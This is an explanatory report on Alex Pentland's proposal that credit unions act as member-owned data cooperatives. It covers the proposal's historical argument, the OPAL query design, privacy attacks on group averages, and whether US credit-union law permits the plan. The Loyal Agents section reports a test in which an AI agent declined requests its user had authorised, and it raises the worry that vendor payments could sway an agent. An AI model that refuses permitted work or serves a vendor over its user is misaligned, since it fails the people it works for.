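# Alex Pentland's proposal for data cooperatives that bargain over personal data

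## Why Pentland wants member-owned institutions to bargain over personal data

A data cooperative is an organisation, owned and governed by its members, that manages their personal data for their benefit. In 2019 Alex "Sandy" Pentland and Thomas Hardjono of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proposed with several co-authors that such organisations should hold copies of their members' data and represent members in dealings with the companies that use it. They considered American credit unions the most ready to take on this role.

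Pentland helped create the MIT Media Lab and pioneered computational social science, which uses large datasets to study how people interact. He is now a fellow at the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The European privacy law of 2018 built on talks he helped lead at the World Economic Forum, according to Stanford HAI's *Sandy Pentland* (2025). Hardjono was chief technology officer of MIT Connection Science, a research initiative that Pentland directed, according to MIT IDE's *Q&A with Sandy Pentland* (2019).

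Pentland wants an institution to stand between people and the firms that profit from their data. It would have a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act in another's interest and not one's own. Lawyers owe this duty to their clients and trustees to their beneficiaries, and an adviser who secretly takes a commission on what she recommends has broken it. The proposal also draws on the credit union, a not-for-profit financial cooperative that takes deposits and makes loans much as a bank does but is owned by the people who save and borrow there.

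### The argument from history

In *Data Cooperatives*, a two-page white paper, Pentland, Hardjono and colleagues (2019) argue mostly from history. They write that the basis of the economy has changed three times in the last 150 years: industrial employment replaced farm work, consumer banking replaced cash and barter, and digital businesses are now replacing physical ones. The first two changes produced Standard Oil, J.P. Morgan and a few others powerful enough to threaten citizens' freedom. Citizens responded by forming trade unions and cooperative banks, which helped to balance power between employers and workers, and between large and small players. The resource in the third change is data, which a small number of companies again control, and the people whose behaviour it records are not represented in negotiations over it. Pentland and his colleagues conclude that citizens need collective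 bodies for data as well. They think Americans can use their credit unions, which already have almost 100 million members.

Pentland has told this history several times, with varying details. In an April 2021 interview, the Oliver Wyman Forum's *The Data Economy We Need*, he said that farmers responded to the big banks in the 1870s and workers responded to industry around 1900. On a December 2025 podcast, SuperDataScience's *Why AI Keeps Failing Society, with Stanford Professor Alex “Sandy” Pentland*, he began in the mid-1800s, when by his account the only banks were in New York, Boston and Philadelphia, and people further west could borrow only on exorbitant terms. He said that farming communities then pooled their money, broke the eastern monopoly and later built much of the electric grid the same way, and that workers noticed and organised too. This is a loose account of banking history,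 since many states had chartered their own banks by then, but his argument does not depend on the dates.

The argument compares data with the two older resources, but the institutions built around those resources worked differently. A cooperative bank freed its members from the big lender by pooling their savings and lending them out again, so it had no need to bargain with J.P. Morgan. A trade union left the employer in place and bargained with him over terms. Pentland's data cooperative would both pool its members' data and negotiate over its use. Members might therefore learn something useful from their pooled records even if no technology company agreed to talk, but only the comparison with unions gives any reason to think that the companies would have to. Pentland also credits legislation with a large part of labour's success. He said in 2025 that child labour and unlimited working hours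 ended when "people changed the laws", which is slightly at odds with the white paper's assurance that credit unions could start under existing law.

The white paper calls for replacing an "individualized asset-based understanding of data control" with a collective system of rights and accountability, but it gives little argument for why individual ownership is too weak. Pentland later explained his reasons. He told Walsh, in *How credit unions could help people make the most of personal data*, that Europe's General Data Protection Regulation was "a good first start", "but ownership isn't enough." A patient cannot tell from her own medical record whether the hospital serves people like her badly, because the pattern shows only across many records. American patients have a legal right to their records, but hospitals often make them hard to get, and Pentland thinks a cooperative asking for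 10,000 at once would be harder to put off. He also told the Oliver Wyman Forum that data is too complicated for anybody, including himself, to understand what the choices are.

The hospital case is the best of these examples because no improvement in individual rights would let one person see a pattern across thousands. The example of the 10,000 records is more limited because it concerns a right that the law already grants, which people can enforce more easily in large numbers. It doesn't show whether they could also win terms that no law requires.

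Pentland and colleagues write that the leaders of the change "could well be trade unions", a view that their white paper's list of co-authors partly explains. J. Penn and Christina Colclough came from UNI Global Union, an international federation of trade unions. Brian Ducharme and Lisa Mandel came from MIT Federal Credit Union, where Ducharme was president and chief executive. Many credit unions have direct ties to a trade union and draw on the same members, and national and global unions could coordinate the work across borders. Pentland and colleagues describe a "critical first step" in which unions secure workers' data rights, primarily through collective bargaining but also through legislation, to protect against manipulation, discrimination and unreasonable surveillance. The same talks would settle which aspects of decent work nobody should quantify.

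That is a bargain with employers, who already negotiate with unions over pay and hours. It is easier to picture than a bargain between a credit union and a social media company. But *Data Cooperatives* (Hardjono and Pentland, 2019), a longer technical paper from May with the same main title, no longer gives trade unions the leading role and mentions them only as a precedent.

### What the cooperative would bargain over

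The white paper proposes that credit unions hold copies of all their members' data, safeguard members' rights, negotiate how companies use the data, alert members to how others are surveilling them, and audit the companies. The May paper adds group purchases, in which the cooperative studies its members' needs and then negotiates discounts and better service for them.

Only the terms of use and the discounts are ordinary matters for negotiation. The cooperative could audit a company only if the company agreed to open its systems or a law required it to, and neither text specifies which. A warning about surveillance might need less cooperation from companies. Hardjono and Pentland describe software on a member's own device that copies the data passing through it. These copies could reveal at least some of what companies collect.

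The proposal gives two examples of how a cooperative could use its members' data. Drivers for Uber or Lyft cannot easily compare their earnings on similar routes and distances, and passengers do not know whether others pay the same for a similar trip. If drivers and passengers pooled the data on their phones, each group could check whether it was getting a fair deal across a wide area. In the second example, the cooperative uses data such as members' locations to find that some are neglecting their health, perhaps by not using medical services available to them. It could then intervene, or negotiate with outside providers for cheaper gyms and health services.

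The cooperative in the January white paper bargains over members' data with the companies that use it, while the one in the May paper bargains with a gym over price. The gym need not hold any data on the members, and the cooperative uses their data only to decide what to ask for. Buyers' clubs have long done something similar, so this part of the plan is modest and fairly easy to believe, but it does not address the data power that the historical argument was about.

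Pentland has also suggested that cooperatives could trade a third thing, their members' business as customers. If credit unions with 50 million members ran data cooperatives, he told Walsh, an entrepreneur with an alternative to Instagram could pitch it to them and gain 10 to 20 million customers "overnight". The figures are illustrative, and reaching them would require at least a fifth of the members to follow their credit union's advice on which app to use.

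Hardjono and Pentland write that the cooperative's goal is to keep analysing the data and share the insights among members, not to "monetize" it. Under proposals to treat data as labour, people would receive something closer to a wage. Other designs for cooperatives also allow for such payment. In *Modernizing Data Control* (2020), for example, members negotiate the terms of use "including any compensation" and value flows back to them.

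### From data cooperatives to data unions

In the July slides *Building a Trustworthy Economy*, Pentland (2020) calls data and AI "major means of production" that must therefore form part of the social contract. Neither of the 2019 texts discusses AI. He describes data and AI as "More like land than money" and lists three ways they differ from other assets: they are valuable only in aggregate, their value depends on context, and people sell control of them rather than possession.

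The comparison with land presumably means that a cooperative can permit one use of its data without giving the data away, just as an owner can rent out a field and still own it. Under the Open Algorithms method in the May paper, approved programs run where the data is stored, and only the answers are sent back. Nine months later, Pentland told the Oliver Wyman Forum that "Data is much like money", because it is worth little until enough of it is gathered in one place. The two comparisons are compatible if the first is about how people grant access to data and the second is about why they should pool it. Neither settles whether anyone should sell. The slides refer to selling control, and in the 2021 interview Pentland mentioned work with musicians and other digital artists on "a more efficient market" for their data, so his 2019 refusal to monetise was not quite a matter of principle.

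The name for these institutions also changed. The slides call for "data unions" to monitor governments as well as companies, and in a pandemic-era interview, DDI's *Time to take back control of our data*, Pentland used "data unions" and "data co-operatives" interchangeably. Other authors reserve "data union" for groups that bargain for payment, so the term's meaning depends on who is using it. In their 2021 MIT Press book, *Building the New Economy*, Pentland, Lipton and Hardjono return to the older name, "data cooperatives". They treat data as a new type of capital and data cooperatives as one building block of a reformed economy, alongside new ways of funding and digital currencies. They also ask why so few control both the data and the AI systems that interpret it.

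By December 2025, Pentland had connected the idea to personal AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as shopping on a person's behalf. He told SuperDataScience that an agent can look at offers and ask a seller specific questions without revealing its user's age, sex or income. He called this "a chance to take back your data". He said agents become stronger when their users form a cooperative. People who share what they have learned about scams and good deals could begin to compete with a company the size of Walmart, which knows a lot about them, because "now you know more about you than they do". The benefits he named were better prices and fewer scams. This is the same kind of bargaining as in the May 2019 paper, but software replaces the credit union's negotiators and the 2019 audits are absent.

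Pentland may be right that the shop learns less about the user, but the company that runs her agent learns more. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) point out in *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief, that an agent acts more effectively the more it knows about its user, and that one with access to many parts of her life can infer illness or financial distress she never disclosed. Bisaha (2026), in *AI agents can save you money*, reported for the American broadcaster NPR that people who want the most from agents must give up more privacy to technology companies. The user's privacy therefore depends on whether the company that runs the agent acts in her interest.

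### Loyal Agents

Pentland's answer is Loyal Agents, a joint project of Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, where he is a faculty lead, and Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products. According to the lab's *Loyal Agents* page, the partners want agents that serve the consumer rather than a vendor or platform. At their second workshop, in September 2025, they met people from Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Visa, among others. Consumer Reports' *Building Trusted AI Agents for Consumers* lists the project's three research questions, all about the relationship between one person and one agent: how agents can transact securely for consumers, what legal duties they should owe their users, and how to keep them in line with users' preferences.

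In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), which the project lists among its publications, language models acting as buyer and seller negotiate the prices of real products. The Human Context Protocol, described on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's page of that name, lets a user carry her preferences from one AI system to another, and the partners have released a working demonstration. Consumer Reports also worked with the software company Genesys to build an agent that passes on a customer's feedback. Consumer Reports' *Prototyping Consumer‑Authorized Agents* gives the example of a shopper who wants to tell a store that its packaging was hard to recycle.

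The most substantial result so far comes from *Loyal Agent Evals*, Greenwood's 2026 report for the project. He surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found none that accepted a duty of loyalty to the user. He proposes that companies building agents on such models write specific duties into their own contracts, and he supplies 47 scenarios to test whether an agent keeps them. He tested gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, under such a contract, and an AI judge passed it in 33 of 40 consumer scenarios and all seven business ones. Among the failures, Greenwood singles out excessive caution, where the model declined requests that its user had authorised.

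These numbers provide little evidence so far about whether an agent stays loyal when a vendor's payment could sway it. The check for this applied in only three of the 47 scenarios, and the model was a stand-in for agents that the project has not yet tested.

By late 2026, Loyal Agents had published no tool for bargaining collectively on people's behalf. The nearest thing is Permission Slip, an app that Consumer Reports launched in 2022, before the project began. It asks companies on a user's behalf to delete her data or stop selling it, and the project's partners have named it as a model for a planned "Consumer Loyal Agent". The app handled nearly 5 million requests, according to Consumer Reports' *Permission Slip’s Next Chapter with DeleteMe*, the May 2026 announcement that the privacy company DeleteMe would take it over. Each request exercised one person's existing legal right, and the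 app didn't negotiate terms for its users as a group. Consumer Reports' *Building Consumer Agency* raises the possibility of agents "organizing collective action" among consumers, but as a thought experiment.

Pentland has lately turned to making AI agents trustworthy in international trade and finance, where he fears bank runs and collapsing markets. His July article *Trusted AI* (Pentland, 2026) describes his work with other academics on technical standards for such agents and does not mention data unions.

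## How the cooperative would store data and answer outside questions

Hardjono and Pentland set out the cooperative's technical design in their May 2019 paper. The design involves three parties: the cooperative; the members who elect its leaders; and queriers, the people or organisations that ask it for answers computed from members' data. The cooperative can also act as a querier itself, for example to study its members' needs before bargaining with a gym.

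Each member has a personal data store, which holds only her data and lets her control who can access it. She uploads files to it, and the copying software on her devices adds the data it collects. She can also remove data, suspend access, or keep several stores. She can host a store with the cooperative, on her own server, or with a cloud company. If the cooperative hosts it, the cooperative must protect it, for example by encrypting it, and may also convert the data to a common format.

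Many small credit unions already share computing services. Hardjono and Pentland describe how one in Vermont might join others in Texas and California to hire a service company, which might itself rent machines from Amazon. A data cooperative could do the same, but its contracts would have to forbid the service company and every subcontractor from looking at or copying members' data.

### Four rules for answering questions

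People can be identified from detailed records even without their names, so the simplest way to answer a querier, handing over members' records with the names removed, would work badly. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and Andrea Gadotti, privacy researchers at Imperial College London, told Vallet (2019), in *Moving beyond de-identification will allow us to find a balance*, that knowing four places and times where someone had been was enough to single that person out 95% of the time in a dataset of 1.5 million people.

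Hardjono and Pentland's cooperative would answer outside questions using Open Algorithms (OPAL), an approach developed at MIT, which has four rules. The querier's algorithm runs where the data is stored. The data never leaves its repository, even as a copy. Each algorithm must be vetted beforehand for bias, discrimination and privacy violations. Answers describe groups, unless a person has given informed consent to an answer about her alone.

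Consent therefore means permission to run a particular vetted algorithm on a member's data, which is more specific than agreeing to a privacy policy. The cooperative has to explain in lay terms what each algorithm does and how members would benefit, and frequent outside queries could make this a lot of work.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a transport researcher wants to know what members who drive for Uber earn per hour. Hardjono and Pentland propose handling such requests with User-Managed Access (UMA), a protocol for granting and checking consent. Each driver has already told the cooperative's authorisation server which requests to allow. The researcher applies to that server for a token (a digital pass) and sends it with her request to the server that holds the data. The data server runs the vetted algorithm and returns a safe answer. The last step is a report, presumably so that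 members can see who has used their data.

Most online services use a simpler standard, OAuth 2.0, which lets a person give one app access to their account with another. It defines roles for the data's owner, an authorisation service and a client that requests access. Hardjono and Pentland find this too simple because a different company may run each part. If a researcher's application runs in the cloud, the cloud company can see any data that passes through the application, even though the company hasn't agreed to any terms.

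Under UMA, the cloud company must identify itself, accept the cooperative's terms and obtain its own token. The exchange takes several rounds, and the company accepts further terms each time it continues to the next round. Hardjono co-wrote UMA's 2015 specification.

The arrangement gives the cooperative a clear legal claim against a company that misuses an answer, but it doesn't physically stop the company from keeping the answer. A small credit union may also struggle to make a large cloud provider accept its terms.

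### Vouching for a member

Some outside questions are about one person. In Hardjono and Pentland's example, a member wants a car loan, and the lender wants proof of her income and spending over the last five years. American lenders now rely on credit-reporting companies such as Equifax, TransUnion and Experian for such information. The member instead asks her cooperative to run its algorithms on her data store. The cooperative puts the result into a signed assertion, a statement about her that carries the cooperative's digital signature. She or the cooperative then sends it to the lender. They can repeat the process until the lender is satisfied.

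Only the member can start this process. The assertion expires after a short period that the lender specifies, and its terms limit it to one purpose, such as a loan of a certain type and amount. Hardjono and Pentland suggest adding a copyright notice to discourage the lender from sharing the assertion. A lender that has to keep a copy for tax purposes could return a signed receipt accepting the terms. Hardjono and Pentland propose fewer restrictions on fixed facts such as age, which a member could carry on her phone as a signed statement and show when buying alcohol.

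These limits would restrain an honest lender, but a loan officer who has read a member's income would still know it after the expiry date. The lender also has reason to be wary of the assertion, because a member fills her own data store and can delete what she likes from it, whereas credit-reporting companies get their records largely from lenders. She could remove an account with missed payments before asking for the assertion. The cooperative would then sign a misleading statement, and Hardjono and Pentland do not explain how it would notice.

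The lender could not always check the calculation either, because the cooperative may use algorithms "private to the cooperative". This is less open than an earlier version of the rules, in which Pentland, Shrier and colleagues (*Towards an Internet of Trusted Data*, 2016) wanted experts to study every algorithm and its developers to publish it.

*Data Cooperatives for Identity Attestations* (Hardjono and Pentland, 2023) added a way for the cooperative to vouch for a member without naming her. The cooperative writes two versions of a statement, one with her name and one without. The nameless version includes a hash of the named one, a short code that changes if anyone alters the document it was computed from. The cooperative signs both versions and sends them to a law firm, which checks that they match, countersigns the nameless one and keeps copies. The countersignature shows that a matching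 named version exists and that legal questions about the person should go to the firm, but it does not vouch for the facts in the statement.

A recipient can ask the law firm whether the statement is still valid. It can also ask for the member's name, which the firm may disclose if it and the recipient operate under compatible legal systems. Hardjono and Pentland prefer this to cryptographic methods that provide full anonymity, which they think have not been standardised or used enough in practice. The member's anonymity then depends on the law firm's files and on who can compel the firm to open them.

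They suggest using these statements on social networks made up of independent providers. A provider could check that a real person is behind a pseudonymous account and filter out bots, and would need the name only in a dispute. They also suggest them for use by cryptocurrency exchanges, which must comply with the "Travel Rule". They say this rule requires a financial institution to pass on the sender's name with a transfer. Regulators would therefore have to accept a lawyer's readiness to supply the name later, which seems optimistic.

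### How an average can expose one driver

Even answers about groups can reveal one person's data. In a made-up example, ten of the ride-share drivers earn an average of $21.00 an hour, or $210.00 combined, and nine of those ten average $20.50, or $184.50 combined. Anyone who sees both averages can subtract the totals and learn that the tenth driver earns $25.50 an hour. Neither answer names anybody, and both algorithms could pass a vetting that looks at one algorithm at a time.

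If only one driver has a wheelchair-accessible car, a querier could work out her earnings by asking for the average earnings of all drivers and then of all drivers without such a car. Members can also suspend access to their data. If the cooperative publishes the average just before and just after one driver withdraws, the difference reveals what she earns.

De Montjoye and Gadotti, who helped build the OPAL software, told Vallet in June 2019 that a malicious analyst can often combine innocent-looking queries in this way. They called protection against all such attacks "still an open research question". Gadotti, Rocher and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research in *Anonymization* and again found that aggregate data does not inherently protect privacy. Hardjono and Pentland require answers that prevent "correlation attacks", but they do not explain how to produce such answers.

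OPAL's builders combine several defences, including limits on queries, audits and added noise. A minimum group size would not protect the tenth driver, because a cooperative that refused questions about fewer than five people would still release both averages. To protect the driver, it would have to remember past questions and refuse any whose group differed from an earlier one by a single driver. Two queriers could also ask one question each and combine the answers, so the cooperative would have to check each new question against everyone's earlier ones.

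Adding noise means changing each answer by a random amount. The standard method is differential privacy, and *TEE-Graph*, a paper on analysing private data in the cloud, contains the usual formula for the size of the noise:

noise scale = (the most that one person's record can change the answer) ÷ ε

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy and less accuracy. If hourly earnings lie between zero and $50 and ε is 1, one record can move the average of ten drivers by at most $5, so the published average would typically be about $5 off. The subtraction multiplies the errors in the two averages by ten and nine, and the estimate of the tenth driver's pay would be off by about $75 on average. That error protects her, but an average of $21 that could easily be $5 off is not much use to the drivers.

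With 1,000 drivers, the error in the average shrinks to about five cents, while an estimate of one driver's pay is still off by about $75. Adding noise therefore works much better for a large cooperative than for a small one. The cooperative must still limit how many questions it answers, because someone who repeated the same question many times could average out the noise.

A credit union could do all this with existing methods. Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have used differential privacy successfully, according to NIST, the American standards agency. But NIST warns that a lack of standards can make the method hard to use well, for example when a software vendor guarantees that nobody can re-identify anyone.

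### Copies, vaults and AI training

In the January white paper, Pentland and colleagues call the credit unions' stores of copied data "vaults". Hardjono and Pentland repeat the image in May and then adopt the rule that data must never leave its repository. That rule is compatible with copying data into a vault only if it takes effect after the copy reaches the member's store. Uber keeps its own records about a driver and can go on using them as before.

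In the 2016 version of OPAL, Pentland and colleagues avoided this problem by proposing to send algorithms to existing databases instead of copying the data. They warned that centralised administration was the weakest link in computer security. A credit union that gathered its members' medical, location and payment records would create a new target for thieves. Hardjono and Pentland also argue that OPAL largely meets the concerns of European privacy law because nobody moves or copies the data. That argument is hard to reconcile with a system that starts by copying everything.

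Members could spread the risk by hosting their own stores, but Hardjono and Pentland acknowledged in 2023 that most people lack the skills to manage such data. Separate stores also make it harder to compute a group answer. Each store holds one person's data, so an algorithm run there produces a result about only that person. To find the ten drivers' average, some part of the system must combine ten individual results, and the May paper does not specify how it would do so without seeing them.

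In 2016, Pentland and colleagues described secure multi-party computation as a solution. It lets several computers calculate a joint result without access to one another's data. In one version, software splits each driver's figure into random-looking pieces and sends them to different computers. Each computer adds up the pieces it holds, and combining these sums gives the total for all drivers without revealing any one driver's figure. Pentland and his colleagues saw OPAL as a transition to such methods.

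Training an AI model would be harder to do within the rules, because developers usually gather training data in one place, which OPAL forbids. In federated learning, a copy of the model goes to each repository, trains on the data there and sends back only the changes to its internal numbers, which another computer combines. Pentland may have had something similar in mind when he said "we need to federate AI" at a seminar reported in MIT IDE's *How to Create a Social Contract for the Digital World* (2019). *Decentralized Data Infrastructures for the New Digital Economy* (Hardjono, 2021) lists federated processing across separately owned repositories as a goal, though not specifically for training AI.

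Federated learning would keep the records where they are, but an attacker may be able to extract information about the people in those records from the finished model. Gadotti and colleagues give this warning about aggregate data, which they take to include trained models. The cooperative could add noise during training, though this would make the model somewhat less accurate. It could also keep the finished model on its own computers and only let outsiders send it questions.

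Keeping the model would also make it easier for the cooperative to honour consent. When a member withdraws, the cooperative leaves her data out of the next average, but a developer who has already taken a trained model away still benefits from her data. The rules could therefore accommodate a model if the cooperative keeps it and controls its answers, but they fit poorly with a developer who wants to own the model.

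### What MIT and its partners built

Pentland and colleagues write in the white paper that the MIT Trust::Data Consortium "has built and demonstrated pilot versions" of systems for recording members' data and storing it in credit union vaults. The consortium brought MIT researchers and companies together to develop open-source software for data sharing and digital identity, according to *TRUST::DATA CONSORTIUM*, its 2018 entry in a directory of standards bodies. The white paper gives no location, number of users or results for the pilots. Hardjono and Pentland reuse most of the passage in May but leave out the sentence about the pilots.

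Pentland told Mutual Interest, in *One of the world's most cited computer scientists...*, that a member could tick a box and her credit union would download all her data. He told Walsh that the software was ready but that "a couple of examples" were still needed to show how the idea works. Pentland names no credit union that used the software, although MIT Federal Credit Union, whose president co-wrote the white paper, would have been an obvious place to start.

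In 2016, Pentland and his colleagues had proposed that the US government set up a much larger test, a "Living Lab" that would try out secure digital identities and data sharing with 10,000 people, then more than 100,000, then over a million. Their suggested sites included Boulder, Austin and Boston.

OPAL's history is better documented, but its setting was rather different. The MIT Media Lab, Imperial College London, the telecoms company Orange and other partners began trials in Senegal and Colombia in 2017, with €1.5 million from the French development agency. The trials used call records held by two phone companies, Sonatel and Telefónica Colombia. Statistics offices, researchers and charities were to query these records to learn, for example, how people move around a country.

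Testers of the first version in Senegal could only view figures for population density, call volume and migration that the software had calculated in advance from 2013 records, and could not run algorithms, according to OPAL's *Status and Plans 2018-19* (2018). Six testers had started in Senegal and five in Colombia by May 2018. By the end of 2018 the platform worked from end to end on real Senegalese data and was undergoing security tests, according to GPSDD's *OPAL Case Study*. Colombia had a server, three years of call records and a demonstration version.

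GPSDD, a partnership that promotes data for development, had given the project $250,000 in seed money, so it was not a neutral observer. GPSDD describes what the testers planned to study, not what they found. IPAR, a Senegalese research organisation, wanted to map weekly markets. Fundación Ideas para la Paz, a Colombian peace organisation, wanted to estimate displacement and identify prisons from which inmates ran extortion schemes by phone. Oehmichen, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *OPAL*, later described the software and evaluated how well it scaled, which doesn't show whether it was useful to anyone.

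The trials included no personal data stores. Each phone company kept all its customers' records on its own servers, so the software did not have to combine results from thousands of separate stores. Customers did not choose which algorithms to allow either. Councils of 10 to 12 organisations were to advise on ethics and privacy in each country. The Senegalese trial shows that a phone company will let outsiders' software analyse its records behind its firewall, though IPAR's contract with Sonatel took time because neither side had done anything like it before.

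OPAL's organisers hoped to expand to ten more countries and another industry by 2025. In September 2019 the Hewlett Foundation, an American charity, gave OPAL another $250,000 to move from pilots to informing government decisions, according to its grant record, *King Baudouin Foundation* (2019). A few months later OPAL's founders asked Flowminder, a non-profit that analyses phone data, to lead the work with phone companies. Flowminder used its own software and worked with the operator Digicel in Haiti, where it planned to offer some older data free and charge for recent figures.

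The name OPAL has since come to mean something even less like a personal data store. *OPAL for Public Data and Good*, by Data-Pop Alliance, one of the original partners, describes it as a platform for coordinating humanitarian work. Its pilot in Senegal combines satellite images with other data and residents' reports to predict floods, and helps officials decide where to put pumps.

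## Whether the law already lets credit unions do this

Pentland and his co-authors treat the legal question as settled. In the white paper, they call their plan for credit unions "technically and legally straightforward". In May 2019, Hardjono and Pentland wrote that federally chartered credit unions "are already legally empowered to act as data cooperatives". Pentland told Mutual Interest that lawyers in his group had discovered this, and that credit unions had acquired the power "by accident" and could act as their members' legal representatives.

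None of the May paper's 14 references is a credit-union statute, regulation or ruling. By 2023 Hardjono and Pentland were more cautious, writing that data cooperatives do not necessarily require new laws but do require "new regulations and oversight", like financial institutions. The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) already regulates federal credit unions, so the claim should be tested against its rules.

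### What a federal charter covers

A federal credit union may do only what the Federal Credit Union Act expressly permits and what is incidental to its business. Most of the express powers are obvious ones, such as taking deposits, making loans and cashing cheques. When NCUA rewrote its rule on incidental powers, it declined a commenter's request to permit every activity that the law did not expressly prohibit (Federal Register, 2001). A credit union that wants to open a data vault therefore needs a power that covers it.

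An incidental activity must pass three tests. It must be convenient or useful to the business of credit unions, it must be equivalent to what they already do or grow logically out of it, and its risks must resemble those they already take. The outcome depends largely on how their business is defined. NCUA defined it as providing financial services that help members save and make good use of credit. The agency kept that definition after one commenter proposed asking instead whether an activity served members' economic and social well-being, a test a data cooperative would easily pass.

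*Incidental Powers* (2022), in the Code of Federal Regulations, already allows credit unions to carry out parts of Pentland's plan. A credit union can gather a member's account information from other institutions and negotiate group discounts, such as the one at the gym. It can also "attest or authenticate a fact" for a member's use. The regulation's examples are notary services and signature guarantees, but a signed assertion about a member's income would not go much further.

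It is harder to argue that the law covers medical records and location histories. A credit union could argue that it already rents out safe deposit boxes, which can hold things unrelated to finance, and that a data vault is the digital equivalent. NCUA has also interpreted the law broadly before. It let credit unions provide internet access, partly because members would use it to reach their accounts, and credit unions may also sell postage stamps and event tickets. But a credit union doesn't look inside its members' deposit boxes, whereas a data cooperative would analyze their data. A leak of thousands of medical histories is also a different kind of risk from a bad loan.

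In 2001, two commenters asked NCUA to let stored-value cards carry "non-monetary information of value to members", but did not explain what information they meant. The agency left its rule unchanged but accepted that new technology might affect how it read the rule later. It does not appear to have ruled since on whether a credit union may store members' non-financial data. A 1996 opinion by McKenna, *Tape Storage Agreement*, allowed two credit unions to keep each other's back-up tapes. Those tapes helped them meet a legal duty to preserve their own records, so the opinion gives little support for storing a member's hospital file.

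The claim is weakest on negotiating for members. NCUA lets a credit union introduce members to outside vendors and negotiate "group discounts or benefits" for them. A lawyer might argue that better privacy terms are such a benefit, but NCUA explained in the same passage of the Federal Register that the credit union does not represent the member when she and the vendor negotiate or make a deal.

The agency also turned down four commenters who wanted credit unions to offer full trust services. It replied that national banks can get permission to act as trustees or in other fiduciary roles, but the Federal Credit Union Act gives credit unions no equivalent authority to do so for their members. They may do so only where another law allows it, as with certain retirement accounts. In a 2016 letter, NCUA let a credit union move a member's money to an insured account elsewhere, as long as it followed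 her explicit written instructions and took no "discretionary action". If the same limit applied to data, it would make bargaining very difficult, because a negotiator has to decide which terms to accept.

A credit union service organisation, a company in which credit unions invest to share work, might be a better vehicle. NCUA's approved activities for such companies in the Code of Federal Regulations (2003) included data storage and acting as a trustee or "in any other fiduciary capacity". NCUA's *CUSO Services* still lists record retention and trust services. However, the work must relate to credit unions' routine daily operations, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *What activities and services are preapproved for CUSOs?* (2013), and NCUA's *CUSO activities* page lists no approvals beyond the standard ones. Such a company also belongs to its investors, so members would own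 the bargaining body only indirectly, through their credit unions.

A credit union could settle the matter by applying to NCUA's board for approval. If the board agreed, every federal credit union would gain the same power. Under the current rule, applicants should first seek an opinion from the agency's lawyers. According to NCUA's *Project Overview*, the agency has proposed clarifying that this step is optional, with comments due by December 14, 2026. The change would simplify an application but add no powers. A state could also authorise the credit unions it charters, but in 2001 NCUA refused to let federal credit unions automatically copy powers granted by their states.

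Pentland's claim is therefore mostly right about financial records and group discounts. It is unproven for other kinds of data, and existing guidance suggests it is wrong about negotiation.

### Whose interests the credit union must serve

Hardjono and Pentland cite Jack Balkin, a Yale law professor, to support the cooperative's fiduciary duty, but his 2016 article, *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment*, is mainly about online companies. Balkin compares these companies with doctors and lawyers. People have to reveal sensitive information to a doctor and cannot easily check what she does with it, so the law forbids her to use it against them. He argues that some online companies are in a similar position and should owe their users similar but narrower duties. A search engine could still sell advertising, but it could not win users' trust and then manipulate them.

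Balkin also had a constitutional reason for the comparison. American companies can challenge restrictions on how they use information as violations of free speech. Courts have long accepted that a lawyer may not reveal a client's secrets, and Balkin thinks similar rules for online companies could survive such a challenge for the same reason. His article supports the idea that lawmakers could impose a duty of loyalty over data, but it does not show that credit unions already have one.

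Lina Khan and David Pozen, then both at Columbia Law School, replied in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that the directors of a company like Facebook already owe duties to the company and its shareholders. Facebook earns more when users spend longer on the site and reveal more about themselves, so its directors could not be loyal to both shareholders and users without giving up much of the business. Khan and Pozen also worried that the fiduciary label would make such companies look trustworthy and distract lawmakers from limiting their size or changing how they make money. Balkin answered that directors must pursue profit within the law, so a legal duty to users would take priority.

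A credit union largely avoids the conflict between users and shareholders, because its members own it and it can return a surplus to them through better rates. This is an advantage over asking Facebook to be loyal to its users, whether or not Balkin is right.

The interests of the membership can also conflict with those of individual members. The Code of Federal Regulations requires a federal credit union's directors to serve the interests of the membership "as a whole". Fink (2024), in *Data cooperative*, similarly says that a cooperative board's first allegiance is to the cooperative. Suppose that most members would let an insurer query their health data in return for a discount, while a few could lose a great deal if the insurer learned of their medical conditions. A director could approve the deal in good faith, but a lawyer for one of those few would have to advise her client against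 it. That member could not sue under the directors' rule, because it creates no private right of action, as NCUA explained in a 2011 letter, though she might have a claim under another law. Asking each member for consent, as the May paper proposes, would help her only if her refusal did not itself reveal something.

The credit union is also a lender, so a member who stores five years of location data with it may later ask it for a mortgage. Federal law generally bars lenders from using medical information in credit decisions, but that rule does not cover a record of late-night casino visits. The credit union would need to keep its loan officers from seeing members' stored data, and the two 2019 texts do not mention this problem.

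A credit union could also be tempted to sell its members' data. NCUA's list of approved activities includes selling statistical or consumer financial information to vendors, subject to privacy law, which is close to the business that Pentland's cooperative is meant to replace. Members could forbid such sales in the bylaws, but they would have to get involved. Mutual Interest, which supports Pentland's proposal, notes that often only a small group attends a credit union's annual meeting. It presents this as an opening for campaigners, though low attendance also gives managers more freedom.

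### What trade unions have that a data cooperative lacks

Under the US National Labor Relations Act of 1935, a private employer must bargain in good faith over pay, hours and working conditions once a majority of a group of workers has chosen a union. The employer need not agree to anything, but refusing to negotiate is illegal. This duty can also cover data. In 1997 the National Labor Relations Board held that an employer had to bargain over installing hidden cameras at work.

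The white paper's plan for trade unions to negotiate over workers' data therefore has some legal basis. A credit union that approached Instagram would have none, because no American statute requires a platform to bargain with its users' representatives. Even under a law modelled on the 1935 act, it would be unclear which users form the group to be represented. Credit unions draw their members from a workplace, an association or an area, and none could represent a majority of Instagram's users.

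*Data Unions*, a note in the *California Law Review*, would address both problems through new regulation. People's data would go first to a union, and a platform that wanted the data would have to negotiate for it. The unions would cover geographical areas, perhaps as branches of one national body, so that a small town would not have to bargain alone. This proposal is much closer to labour law than Pentland's plan is, and it departs much further from existing law.

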